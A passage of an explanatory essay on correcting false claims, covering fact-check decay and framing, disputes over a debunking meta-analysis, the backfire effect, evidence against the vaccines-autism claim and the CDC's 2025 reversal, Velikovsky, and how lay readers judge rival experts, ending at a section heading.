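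Other research found that corrections fade even faster. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which the effects of fact-checks largely disappeared within two weeks. Short reminders about accuracy made the effects last significantly longer. The researchers' summary, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), suggests that the correction is no longer "top of mind", though not necessarily forgotten. Swire-Thompson and colleagues explain the fading differently, but both explanations support repeating the correction.

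If a correction needs renewing every two weeks, the refuter has to deliver it 26 times a year. He can reuse the text, but he has to reach the same people each time, which on social media depends partly on whether readers share it.

### "It is true that" and "it is false that"

The wording of a correction affects how people respond to it. Batista, Calvo and Telhami (2024) showed 2,091 American adults one of two versions of a Facebook post about President Zelensky in *The use of Confirmation and Refutation frames in Fact-Checking War Related Misinformations*. Some read that it was true that he had remained in Ukraine, and others that it was false that he had left. The two versions carry the same information, but 39 per cent of those shown the "true" version said they would like, share or comment on it, compared with 24 per cent of those shown the "false" one.

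Aruguete, Batista and colleagues (2024), in *Framing fact-checks as a "confirmation" increases engagement with corrections of misinformation*, found the same pattern with posts about a COVID-19 vaccine. Their 9,512 respondents lived in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia, and the "true" wording raised engagement by 13 to 18 percentage points. Their "false" version was also harder to read, because it said it was false that the vaccine was not effective. The American experiment avoided this by using "left" as the opposite of "remained", and people took about the same time to read each version.

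The gain was almost entirely in likes. In the American experiment, 6.1 per cent of participants would share the "true" version and 4.6 per cent the "false" one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sharing rose clearly in only one of the four Latin American countries. Batista and colleagues attribute the result to the more positive feel of the word "true". Their figures only partly support this. The "true" version made more people happy and fewer angry, but also made more people sad, fearful and stressed.

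Neither experiment measured what people believed or remembered afterwards. The more popular reply to the monkey slogan may be less useful. "It is true that humans and monkeys share an ancestor" might get more likes than a post that starts with the slogan and explains the mistake. But it doesn't mention the ladder or remind readers of the false claim, and such reminders made retractions more effective.

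### How much corrections achieve

Corrections still work, at least for a while. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes from meta-analyses that debunking generally reduces false beliefs but does not eliminate them. It cites fact-checks that worked in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Conspiracy beliefs are harder to shift, but Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports a meta-analysis in which fact-checking and alternative explanations modestly reduced them.

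Ordinary users can make effective corrections too. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword by reducing the perceived accuracy* describes experiments with more than 6,600 people in Britain, Italy and Germany. Critical comments from other users made false news posts seem less accurate, but comments that wrongly called a true post false also lowered belief in it. Calling something false is therefore also easy for people who make false claims, and a reader who can't check the post may not be able to tell a correction from an attack.

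A prominent 2023 meta-analysis of 75 studies by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín seemed to show that attempts to debunk false claims about science had, on average, not succeeded. After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, explained what went into this average. Suppose a false story raises people's belief in a claim from 30 to 70 on a 100-point scale, and a correction brings it down to 50. The correction has lowered belief by 20 points, but belief is still 20 points higher than before the story. The meta-analysis counted reductions like this as positive and the remaining damage as negative, then averaged them, which gives zero in this example. Simmons compared this to telling someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five that the diet had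 no effect.

A score of zero means that the correction undid half of the story's effect on belief. If the story raises belief by M and the correction lowers it by C, then M − C remains. The positive and negative entries cancel when C = M − C, or when C is half of M.

Simmons separated the two kinds of effect and found that corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations, leaving 0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They estimated that 35 per cent of the papers they examined had cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections do little or nothing.

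In *Reply to*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) answered their critics, putting the correction effect at 0.39 and saying they had never suggested it was zero. They had used "debunking" to mean getting rid of a false belief, not just weakening it. Only 28 per cent of the experiments measured both how much a correction reduced the false belief and how much of the belief remained, so combining the two measures gave more data for studying what makes corrections more or less effective. They also saw signs that researchers leave ineffective corrections unpublished, and that those who study lingering beliefs leave out cases in which little of the belief remains.

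The critics are right about the headline result, since few readers would guess that "not successful" could describe a correction that removes half of a false belief. But the possibility of unpublished failures is a good reason to treat 0.39 as optimistic. Simmons also warned against quoting his averages, because the studies were too different for an average to mean much. The evidence probably supports nothing more precise than that corrections remove about half of a false belief at first.

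An earlier meta-analysis, *Debunking*, covered 6,878 people and found that corrections had much larger effects, between 1.14 and 1.33 standard deviations. The effect of the false beliefs that remained after correction was also large, at 0.75 to 1.06. Corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the falsehood. This could be a particular problem with the monkey slogan, because readers have to supply the argument behind its question.

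The evidence is mixed on whether a short reply works as well as a long one. According to the American Psychological Association's statement, debunking works best with a detailed reason. But *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021) describes an experiment with 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story. Some got a simple explanation and others a detailed one, in either direct or hedged language, and the style of the correction made very little difference. However, a false news story may need less explanation than the monkey question, because a reader can accept that an event never happened without learning anything new about how the world works.

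### Whether correcting makes things worse

For years, many writers on misinformation warned of the backfire effect, but the Erfurt experiments found no sign of it. The best-known evidence for the effect came from four experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. Participants read mock news articles, some of which included a correction of a politician's misleading claim. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found.

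Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose issues on which backfire seemed likely, but no correction produced it. Kathryn Haglin repeated a later flu vaccine experiment by Nyhan and Reifler and did not get their result either.

Another version of the warning concerned familiarity. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2017), in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade*, cautioned that articles that set myths against facts may backfire because they repeat the myths. The illusory truth effect made this a reasonable worry, but Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, point out that rigorous studies have failed to find such a backfire effect. About 10 per cent of the participants who got corrections in the study by Swire-Thompson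 and colleagues did end the month believing the false claims more than they had at the start, but some people's ratings will drift upwards over a month whatever they read. A refuter can therefore quote the monkey slogan in his reply without much fear of promoting it among people who have already seen it.

A bad reply could still backfire. Gwern Branwen's essay *Biased information as anti-information* argues that this can be rational, because people expect an advocate to use his best arguments, so a weak one suggests that he has nothing better. In the essay's worked example, arguments for true claims are, on average, slightly stronger than arguments for false ones. An advocate presents his four best arguments, all slightly better than average. They raise the odds that he is right by 29 per cent if he chose them from six, but cut the odds by 60 per cent if he chose them from ten, because someone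 with ten arguments for a true claim would probably have had better ones.

By this reasoning, an insult is a risky answer to the monkey question. If readers assume that defenders of evolution have had plenty of time to find a good reply, and then see them call the questioner stupid, they have some reason to suspect that the defenders never found one. Wood and Porter tested factual corrections, not insults, so their results don't rule this out.

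## The claim that vaccines cause autism

The claim that vaccines cause autism came from a paper about 12 children. Since 1998, researchers in seven countries have answered it with more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people, and have found no link. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, gave these figures in a statement that the fact-checking site FactCheck.org quoted in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025).

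### Twelve children in London

In February 1998, Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and 12 colleagues published a paper in The Lancet about children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight of the children linked the first symptoms to the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The study had no comparison group, and Wakefield and his colleagues conceded that they had not proved a link. At a press conference, however, Wakefield advised giving the three vaccines separately.

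Coincidence could easily have led parents to connect the MMR vaccine with autism. British children got their first MMR injection soon after their first birthday, around the age when many parents first notice signs of autism. Suppose 600,000 children are born in a year, 1 per cent of them are autistic, and 90 per cent get the vaccine. That makes 5,400 vaccinated autistic children. If one in 12 of their parents first notices signs in the month after the injection, 450 families a year will have seen the signs follow the vaccine, even if it doesn't cause autism.

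In February 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported in The Sunday Times that Wakefield had taken money from lawyers who were preparing to sue the vaccine's manufacturers, and that some of the 12 children were the lawyers' clients. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation the next month. In January 2010 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. The Lancet retracted the paper in February, and the council removed him from the medical register in May.

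Deer then compared the paper with the children's medical records. In the BMJ in January 2011, he reported that five of the 12 had shown signs of developmental problems before the vaccine, although the paper described them all as previously normal. Three of the nine children it listed as having regressive autism had no autism diagnosis. Wakefield denies fraud. Readers of The Lancet could not have found this, because the records were confidential and came out largely through the council's hearings. The Lancet retracted the paper 12 years after publishing it.

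Exposing Wakefield's fraud removed the evidence for his claim, but it didn't show that the claim was false. A fraudulent paper can reach a true conclusion by luck, so researchers still had to compare autism rates in children who had received the vaccine and children who had not.

### What the large studies found

Much of the best evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can use national registers to link every child's vaccinations to later diagnoses. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues reported on 537,303 Danish children. The relative risk of autism after the MMR vaccine was 0.92, where 1 means no difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated children. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 0.68 to 1.24. In a second study, published in 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 children and found a relative risk of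 0.93, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.02.

These studies were observational, meaning that the researchers did not decide who got the vaccine. Parents who vaccinate may differ from parents who don't, and this could hide a real harm. Anjali Jain and colleagues found such a difference in 2015, among 95,727 American children with older siblings. By the age of five, 92 per cent of children whose older siblings were not autistic had received MMR, compared with 86 per cent of those with an autistic older sibling. Because autism runs in families, the second group was also more likely to be autistic (6.9 per cent against 0.9 per cent). Comparing all the vaccinated children with all the unvaccinated ones would therefore make the vaccine look protective. Jain and her colleagues instead compared them within each group, and found no increase in risk in either.

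A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but doctors would have to leave half the children unprotected against measles. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told FactCheck.org that this would be unethical, and that for the same reason nobody runs randomised trials of parachutes.

Japan stopped using MMR in 1993 and gave separate injections instead, which allowed a different kind of test. Hideo Honda and colleagues studied children in one part of Yokohama, where MMR uptake fell from about 70 per cent among those born in 1988 to zero among those born in 1993 and later. Autism diagnoses kept rising, when they should have levelled off or fallen if the combined injection had been causing a large share of cases.

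### Why a null result leaves room for doubt

A null result, in which researchers find no detectable difference, can only limit how large an effect might be. How tightly it does so depends on the number of children. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of autism without and with the vaccine. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5 per cent level, which gives a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

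| Rate without vaccine | Rate with vaccine | Increase in risk | Children needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 100% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 10% | about 163,000 |
| 1% | 1.01% | 1% | about 15.6 million |

The required sample grows so fast because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a 1 per cent increase would take 31 million children, more than eight years of American births, and half of them would have to go unvaccinated. No sample size is large enough to exclude every increase. More data also can't remove a bias like the one Jain and her colleagues found, so at some point a larger study only measures the bias more precisely.

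The upper limit of the 2019 Danish study's estimate was a 2 per cent increase in the risk of autism. If 1 per cent of children are autistic anyway, that is at most two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated children. Someone defending the claim can still say that the vaccine harms only a few susceptible children. If it caused autism in one child in 100,000, the study would have contained about six extra cases among more than 6,500, too few to detect. Hviid and his colleagues examined some possibly susceptible groups, such as children with autistic siblings, and found no increased risk, but a defender of the claim can always propose a group that they didn't examine.

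Researchers have found rare harms from other vaccines. *RFK Jr.'s Next Move* (Offit, 2026) lists several, including a 1976 swine flu vaccine that occasionally caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Paul Offit is a paediatrician and one of the best-known critics of the anti-vaccine movement, but his examples are good evidence that vaccine researchers report harm when they find it. A small effect on autism would be harder to detect than harms like this. Guillain-Barré syndrome is so rare that one extra case per 100,000 people is a large increase, and it appears within weeks of vaccination. Autism would already affect 1,000 of 100,000 children, and its signs emerge gradually.

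Someone refuting the claim that vaccines cause autism is in a weak position if its supporters demand proof of no effect. In mathematics, one counterexample can refute a general claim, but one healthy vaccinated child doesn't refute this claim, because nobody says that vaccines make every child autistic. Refuting it is much easier if both sides agree in advance on what size of effect would matter. Wakefield's supporters blamed MMR for an epidemic, not for one case in 100,000, and the Danish studies were easily large enough to rule out MMR as the cause of an epidemic.

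### From MMR to mercury to aluminium

The suspected cause also changed, from MMR to thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, and later to the number of vaccines and to aluminium salts, which strengthen the immune response to some vaccines. MMR contains neither thimerosal nor aluminium, so research on MMR could not test the claims about those ingredients.

In 1999, American health authorities and paediatricians asked manufacturers to remove thimerosal from children's vaccines as a precaution. By 2001, manufacturers had removed it from all routine childhood vaccines except some flu vaccines, but autism diagnoses continued to rise. In a study published in 2003, Hviid and colleagues compared Danish children who had received a whooping cough vaccine containing thimerosal with those who had received a version without it.

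Testing the theory that children get too many vaccines required another method. Frank DeStefano and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the antigens, the substances that the immune system learns to recognise, in each child's vaccines. In 2013 they reported that autistic children had not received more antigens than other children. By then the full American schedule to the age of two contained at most 315 antigens, compared with several thousand in the late 1990s, mainly because manufacturers had replaced an old whooping cough vaccine. Children were getting more injections but fewer antigens, so "too many vaccines" could mean opposite things depending on which was counted.

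Hviid and other Danish researchers answered the aluminium claim in July 2025, with records on more than 1.2 million children.

| Suspect | Study | Children | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR | Denmark, 2002 | 537,303 | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |
| MMR | Denmark, 2019 | 657,461 | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02) |
| Thimerosal | Denmark, 2003 | 467,450 | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) |
| Number of antigens, per 25 extra by age two | United States, 2013 | 1,008 | 0.999 (0.998 to 1.001) |
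| Aluminium, per extra milligram | Denmark, 2025 | 1.2 million | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.97) |

The 2013 figure is an odds ratio, which is read in much the same way. The aluminium figure covers all the neurodevelopmental disorders in the study together. The apparent protective effect of aluminium is more likely to have arisen because some parents delayed vaccinating children who already seemed unwell.

Scientists change their hypotheses all the time, and doing so is not dishonest in itself. It would be reasonable here if there were independent grounds for thinking that something in vaccines causes autism. But Wakefield's paper was the main reason for suspecting vaccines, and it gave no reason to suspect mercury or aluminium. Each time the hypothesis changed, researchers refuting it had to find new exposure data and start again. Someone can name a new suspect in a sentence, but the large Danish study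 of aluminium came out 11 years after the 2014 paper that American officials now cite as evidence against aluminium.

That 2014 paper compared national trends in autism and in the aluminium content of the vaccine schedule. Both had risen, as had many other things. Mandell called this kind of comparison the weakest form of epidemiological evidence.

According to KFF Health News' *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has also blamed autism on circumcision and on Tylenol taken during pregnancy. Large studies found no support for either idea.

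### The CDC reverses its position

Kennedy, who once chaired the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, took charge of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in February 2025. On 19 November 2025 the CDC, which is part of HHS, replaced its page on vaccines and autism. On the new page, the CDC calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies have not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. The page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but with an asterisk and a footnote explaining that the heading stayed because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy. Cassidy, a doctor, had backed Kennedy's nomination after Kennedy promised to keep such statements.

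The CDC's reason is literally true, because no study can rule out every possible effect of a vaccine, or of anything a child eats or touches. Offit wrote, in a post quoted by The Atlanta Voice, that an honest CDC would add that chicken nuggets might cause autism too. Hviid said the change reverses the burden of proof. The CDC's better point is that researchers have not tested every infant vaccine on its own. They have mostly tested ingredients that several vaccines share, which is a sensible way to check a theory about ingredients but doesn't provide a separate study of each product.

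The CDC's treatment of the Danish aluminium study is harder to defend. On its page, the agency picks out results from two of the 15 supplementary figures and tables, including a higher risk of one autism-related diagnosis in part of the study period. The journal's editor pointed out that the secondary analyses contained more than 540 comparisons. If aluminium had no effect and the comparisons were independent, about 27 would be statistically significant by chance, and about half of those would suggest harm. Kennedy called on the journal to retract the study, and it refused.

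HHS used to recommend vaccinating every child against 17 diseases. In January 2026 it cut the number to 11. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked both the new schedule and Kennedy's appointment of 13 members to the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. The government appealed in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*.

President Trump then bypassed the court with an executive order on 10 August. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) recognises a list of 11 diseases and encourages states to revise their school requirements to match. It also calls for research into alternatives to aluminium and, once they are available, separate measles, mumps and rubella injections, which Wakefield recommended in 1998. The order doesn't mention autism, but Trump repeatedly linked autism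 to the number of vaccines at the signing, according to the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), while admitting that "we do not know exactly what the cause is".

A week later, KFF Health News reported that Kennedy's research had produced no evidence of a link and had missed its deadline. On 8 October HHS announced a programme to study vaccine injuries, pay doctors for reporting suspected cases and search medical records for more. The administration has therefore changed its advice before finding evidence to justify the change.

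HHS may yet find something that looks like evidence. Kennedy said at the signing that it was pursuing dozens of studies and analyses. Suppose there are 24 independent ones and vaccines have no effect on autism. With two-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant harm. Such a result would be more likely to mislead people if HHS published it alone than if it published all 24 together.

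### Claimants who do not stop

In September 2026, 16 years after the retraction, Kennedy gave the main speech at a Children's Health Defense conference. Defend Public Health's *RFK Jr.'s Secretive Autism Crusade Endangers People With Autism* (2026), a campaign group's hostile account of the speech, reports that he praised Wakefield for "courageously" raising questions about vaccines.

Economists and physicists have studied what happens when a population contains "stubborn agents", people who influence others but never change their own minds. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed in 2013 that when stubborn agents disagree with each other, the people around them never settle on a shared opinion. A much simpler version shows why persistence matters. Let x be the average belief in a claim, from 0 (everyone rejects it) to 1 (everyone accepts it). Claimants pull belief towards 1 at rate a, and refuters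 pull it towards 0 at rate b:

change in x = a(1 − x) − bx

Belief stops changing when the two pulls balance, at x = a/(a + b). If both sides are equally active, it settles at 0.5. If refuters appear only a quarter as often as claimants, it settles at 0.8. This level doesn't depend on where belief starts, so a refuter who persuades everyone and then stops has no lasting effect. Suppose a is 0.1 a year and b is 0.4, which keeps belief at 0.2. If all the refuters stop, belief passes 0.5 in less than five years.

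The model also shows why it matters when an official body changes sides. Suppose refuters are four times as active as claimants, and the CDC accounts for a quarter of the refuters' activity. When the CDC starts to support the claim, the ratio of refuting to claiming falls from 4:1 to 3:2, and belief eventually doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

People who refute false claims may also give up because of how others treat them. *Establishing a taxonomy of potential hazards associated with communicating medical science* (Grimes, Brennan and O'Connor, 2020) surveyed 101 people who explain medical science to the public. Nearly 92 per cent had experienced abuse, and 39 per cent had faced legal intimidation or malicious complaints to employers or professional bodies. One respondent avoided doing more public work for fear of such treatment. The percentages may be too high for the profession as a whole because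 the respondents were volunteers, or too low because the survey could not reach people who had already quit.

The model leaves out a lot. Evidence has no effect in it, so a true claim and a false one do equally well if their supporters are equally active. Everyone meets both sides at the same rates, whereas real people choose their company and trust their own doctor more than a stranger. The model doesn't account for measles outbreaks that frighten parents into vaccinating. It also treats the hundredth repetition like the first, although repetition alone can make a claim seem truer. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone is unsure or that half the population is certain, which would call for very different responses.

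### What people believe and do

Most Americans do not accept the claim, though many aren't sure. Gallup found that 6 per cent of adults thought vaccines cause autism in 2015 and 13 per cent in 2024. The share who said vaccines do not cause it fell from 41 to 36 per cent, and about half were unsure both times. When the health research organisation KFF asked in April 2025 whether it was true or false that MMR had been proven to cause autism, only about a quarter said it was definitely or probably true. Most of the unsure people in Gallup's polls therefore probably lean towards rejecting the claim. All these surveys came before the CDC changed its page, so they don't measure the effect of that change.

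In the simple model, an average belief of a quarter would mean that refuters were three times as active as claimants. It could equally mean that they were no more active but much more persuasive, perhaps because many of them were family doctors. We can't tell from the survey figures which explanation is right.

The share of American children starting kindergarten with both doses of MMR has also fallen, from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.5 per cent in 2024–25. Over the last year of that period, the share with an exemption from at least one required vaccine rose from 3.3 to 3.6 per cent, a record, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS revives childhood vaccine task force*. The pandemic and arguments over COVID-19 vaccines probably account for some of this. These changes are small, but measles spreads so easily that about 95 per cent of people need to be immune to prevent outbreaks,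 so a claim that most parents reject can still do a lot of damage if a few per cent act on it.

Vaccination rates can recover even if the people making the false claims never concede. In England, MMR uptake among two-year-olds fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to 80 per cent in 2003–04. Ten years later it was back above 92 per cent, although it has since dropped below 90. Ireland saw a faster recovery in uptake of the HPV vaccine, which protects against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Uptake had fallen from 87 to 51 per cent amid false stories about the vaccine's safety. Grimes and colleagues credit the recovery to an alliance of doctors, researchers and patients who campaigned for the vaccine. One of the patients, Laura Brennan, co-wrote their paper but died before it was published.

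## Lay readers and the theories of Immanuel Velikovsky

Few parents could check the Danish vaccine studies. They have to decide whom to believe, and so does anyone who reads a technical argument outside their own field. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes how badly this can go. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos* (1952), in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote the history of the ancient Near East. The book seemed so obviously correct that Alexander hardly saw the point of looking for rebuttals. When he did read some, they seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for it. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He changed his mind several more times.

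Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Some were almost as clever as him, and all of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but they contradicted each other. They explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a wave from a meteor strike. All four theories seemed practically proven, but at most one could be right, so theories that seemed proven to him were wrong at least three times out of four. He could work this out without knowing any ancient history. He decided that he was gullible on the subject and accepted what professors of archaeology said.

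### What Velikovsky claimed

Velikovsky was a Russian-born psychoanalyst who became famous in 1950 with *Worlds in Collision*. He argued that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, and that it passed close to the Earth around 1500 BC and caused the plagues in the Book of Exodus. Egyptian records don't seem to mention these events. In *Ages in Chaos* he argued that historians had looked for them in records from the wrong period, because they had dated much of Egyptian history five or six centuries too early.

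Moving the dates produces some striking matches. In an Egyptian poem, the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, the river is blood, like the Nile in the first plague. Hatshepsut, a female pharaoh who sent an expedition to a land called Punt, becomes the Queen of Sheba, who visited King Solomon. Her successor Thutmose III becomes Shishak, the pharaoh who plundered Jerusalem after Solomon's death. Velikovsky filled a long book with such matches, which makes them look like more than coincidence.

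Critics point out that the poem complains of foreigners entering Egypt, whereas in Exodus they leave. Hatshepsut's carvings of Punt show African animals, but a defender can reply that, according to the Bible, Solomon's ships brought home apes and ivory, so such animals could have reached his kingdom too.

Radiocarbon dating is much stronger evidence. In 2010 Christopher Bronk Ramsey and colleagues dated more than 200 plant samples and found that the New Kingdom, the period that includes Hatshepsut, began between 1570 and 1544 BC. That agrees with the historians and rules out a shift of five centuries. But Velikovsky had argued decades earlier that cosmic catastrophes would have changed the amount of radiocarbon in the air. Specialists can answer this too, because they calibrate the method against tree rings of known age.

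Velikovsky is wrong, but a lay reader can't establish that alone, because it requires reading Egyptian and Hebrew and knowing some nuclear physics and the study of tree rings. Even scholars are lay readers in most of these fields. The astronomer Carl Sagan recalled a distinguished professor of Semitics who thought the ancient history in *Worlds in Collision* was nonsense but was impressed by the astronomy, whereas Sagan held roughly the opposite view.

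### When it makes sense to ignore both sides

Alexander's name for his response is epistemic learned helplessness. If somebody offers him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different from what historians believe, he will agree that it makes sense and then refuse to change his mind. He defends this with a rule from probability theory:

odds after reading = odds before × (chance that a true theory would convince him ÷ chance that a false one would)

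Suppose Alexander gave Velikovsky's theory a 1 per cent chance of being right before he opened the book. If true and false theories are equally likely to convince him, the chance stays at 1 per cent. If true theories convince him 90 per cent of the time and false ones 60 per cent, the chance rises to 1.5 per cent. Alexander says he would not admit even the slightest possibility that such an argument was right. This goes further than his rule allows, though not by much in this example.

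The fraction is probably close to 1 for famous cranks, because readers mostly come across the persuasive ones. Suppose only one false theory in 20 would convince him. If 100 cranks each write a book and his friends recommend the most convincing, there is a 99 per cent chance that it will fool him.

Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He reserves his refusal to be persuaded for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks less educated people should refuse far more often, because otherwise politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking partners could argue them into anything.

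The rule does not tell anyone what to believe in the first place. Alexander relied on the professors, but a reader who grew up among Velikovsky's followers could use the same rule to ignore the professors. Lay readers therefore need a reason to trust one side more, other than how convincing its arguments sound.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Plato had Socrates ask whether a man can tell a real doctor from somebody who pretends to be one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked a similar question about a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no opinion of his own that he trusts on the subject. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, the experts' credentials, their interests and biases, and their past records.

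Most of the statements in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check them. But the novice can still watch two experts argue. If one rebuts everything the other says and her own points go unanswered, that is some evidence that she knows more. Velikovsky does well on this test, since he spent much of the rest of his life answering critics while most Egyptologists ignored him. A claimant can easily appear to win in this way when nobody in the audience can tell a good answer from a bad one. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth replies may show only that a debater has practised or a witness has been coached.

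#### Counting experts

Almost all Egyptologists and astronomers reject Velikovsky, but counting heads can mislead. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If H is the disputed theory, and X and Y are two people who accept it, the strength of their combined evidence is

[P(X accepts H | H true) ÷ P(X accepts H | H false)] × [P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, H true) ÷ P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, H false)]

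If X is four times as likely to accept the theory when it is true as when it is false, X's acceptance multiplies the odds that it is true by 4. If Y is equally reliable and investigates independently, Y's acceptance multiplies them by 4 again, for a total of 16. A disciple who always agrees with X leaves the odds unchanged, so the total stays at 4 even with a thousand disciples. Goldman shows that even a follower who sometimes disagrees with X adds no evidence if he is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

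Many Egyptologists learned the same dates from the same books, so although they are not disciples, 500 of them provide far fewer than 500 independent opinions. The physicists who date plant remains use a different method, so their agreement is worth more. A novice has to know something about both fields to see this, which is a problem for judging claims by expert agreement.

People who make false claims can also build an alternative body of experts. Velikovsky's supporters had their own journals, including *Pensée* and *Kronos*, as well as societies and conferences. They could explain the consensus against him as suppression. Some astronomers made that explanation more believable in 1950 by threatening to boycott the textbooks of his publisher, Macmillan, which then gave up his bestselling book.

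#### Credentials and interests

Velikovsky had a medical degree but no professional training in Egyptology or astronomy. This lack of training counts against him, though prestige from another field can make a person's claims seem more credible. His admirers liked to mention his friendship with Albert Einstein, who discussed the theory with him at length but did not accept it.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug company sponsors. This test doesn't settle much about Velikovsky, because he made money from his books and the professors had reputations to protect. It is also very easy to accuse the other side of bias. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field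 shares, since an outsider will find it hard to detect and the field's other experts won't reveal it.

#### Past record

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the novice's best evidence, because some esoteric claims become easy to check later. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone outside there will be able to tell.

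Velikovsky said that Venus must be hot, and in 1953 he suggested that Jupiter emits radio noise. Astronomers detected the noise in 1955 and later found that the surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead. In 1962 the physicist Valentine Bargmann and the astronomer Lloyd Motz credited him with both predictions in a letter to the journal *Science*, although they disagreed with his theories.

Velikovsky's successful predictions are less impressive when his failures are counted too. He also expected hydrocarbons in the clouds of Venus, but the clouds consist mainly of sulphuric acid. A claimant who makes 20 predictions, each with a one in ten chance of coming true by luck, has a 61 per cent chance of at least two successes, and his supporters can then publicise only those. Astronomers can't select their successes this way when predicting eclipses, because they publish the date and place of every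 one in advance.

Past record is still the hardest of the five cues to fake, provided that somebody keeps the full list. But it helps only with claims that eventually become easy to check, and nobody will ever be able to observe directly when Hatshepsut reigned. Experiments are needed to show how often such cues lead novices to the right side, and researchers on AI debate have since measured something close to this.

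### Newcomers to an AIDS-denial forum

An online forum gives some evidence of how people react to rival experts when their own health is at stake. For *An AIDS-Denialist Online Community on a Russian Social Networking Service* (2014), Meylakhs, Rykov and colleagues observed a group of about 13,000 members for nine months in 2013. Its leading members denied that HIV exists or that it causes AIDS. The researchers collected 4,821 posts and comments, often within minutes or hours after they appeared, because moderators quickly deleted those that defended the medical view.

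The denialists imitated most of Goldman's evidence. They cited dissenting scientists such as Kary Mullis, who had won a Nobel prize, though for a method of copying DNA. They said that AIDS doctors wanted to sell pills, while the denialists had no financial stake. They also used a lot of jargon, which can make a writer seem knowledgeable to readers who don't understand it.

Many newcomers had understandable reasons for doubt. One woman had tested positive, but her husband tested negative even though they had unprotected sex. Another saw the amount of virus in her blood fall from 85,000 to 25,000 without treatment. Both results are consistent with the science of HIV, but they contradict the simple version patients usually hear, in which an infected person always infects a partner and always gets worse without drugs.

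Most of the undecided newcomers stayed undecided. One of them saw no point in going through the articles and videos because "both sides have a lot of evidence". Meylakhs and colleagues found only a few who thanked the group for removing their doubts about denialism, and one who came to accept the medical view. This suggests that exposure to bad arguments does not convert people quickly. But many established members said they too had once had doubts, so some of the undecided may have become denialists later. The researchers also couldn't tell what happened to people who read the forum without posting.

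Like Alexander, the undecided newcomer gave up on arguments, but unlike him did not fall back on the experts. Staying undecided makes little difference to a reader of ancient history, but for somebody with HIV it may mean not taking the drugs. Meylakhs and colleagues cite an estimate that South Africa's refusal under President Mbeki to provide these drugs in state hospitals led to more than 300,000 deaths.

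### Dismissing an argument without finding its flaw

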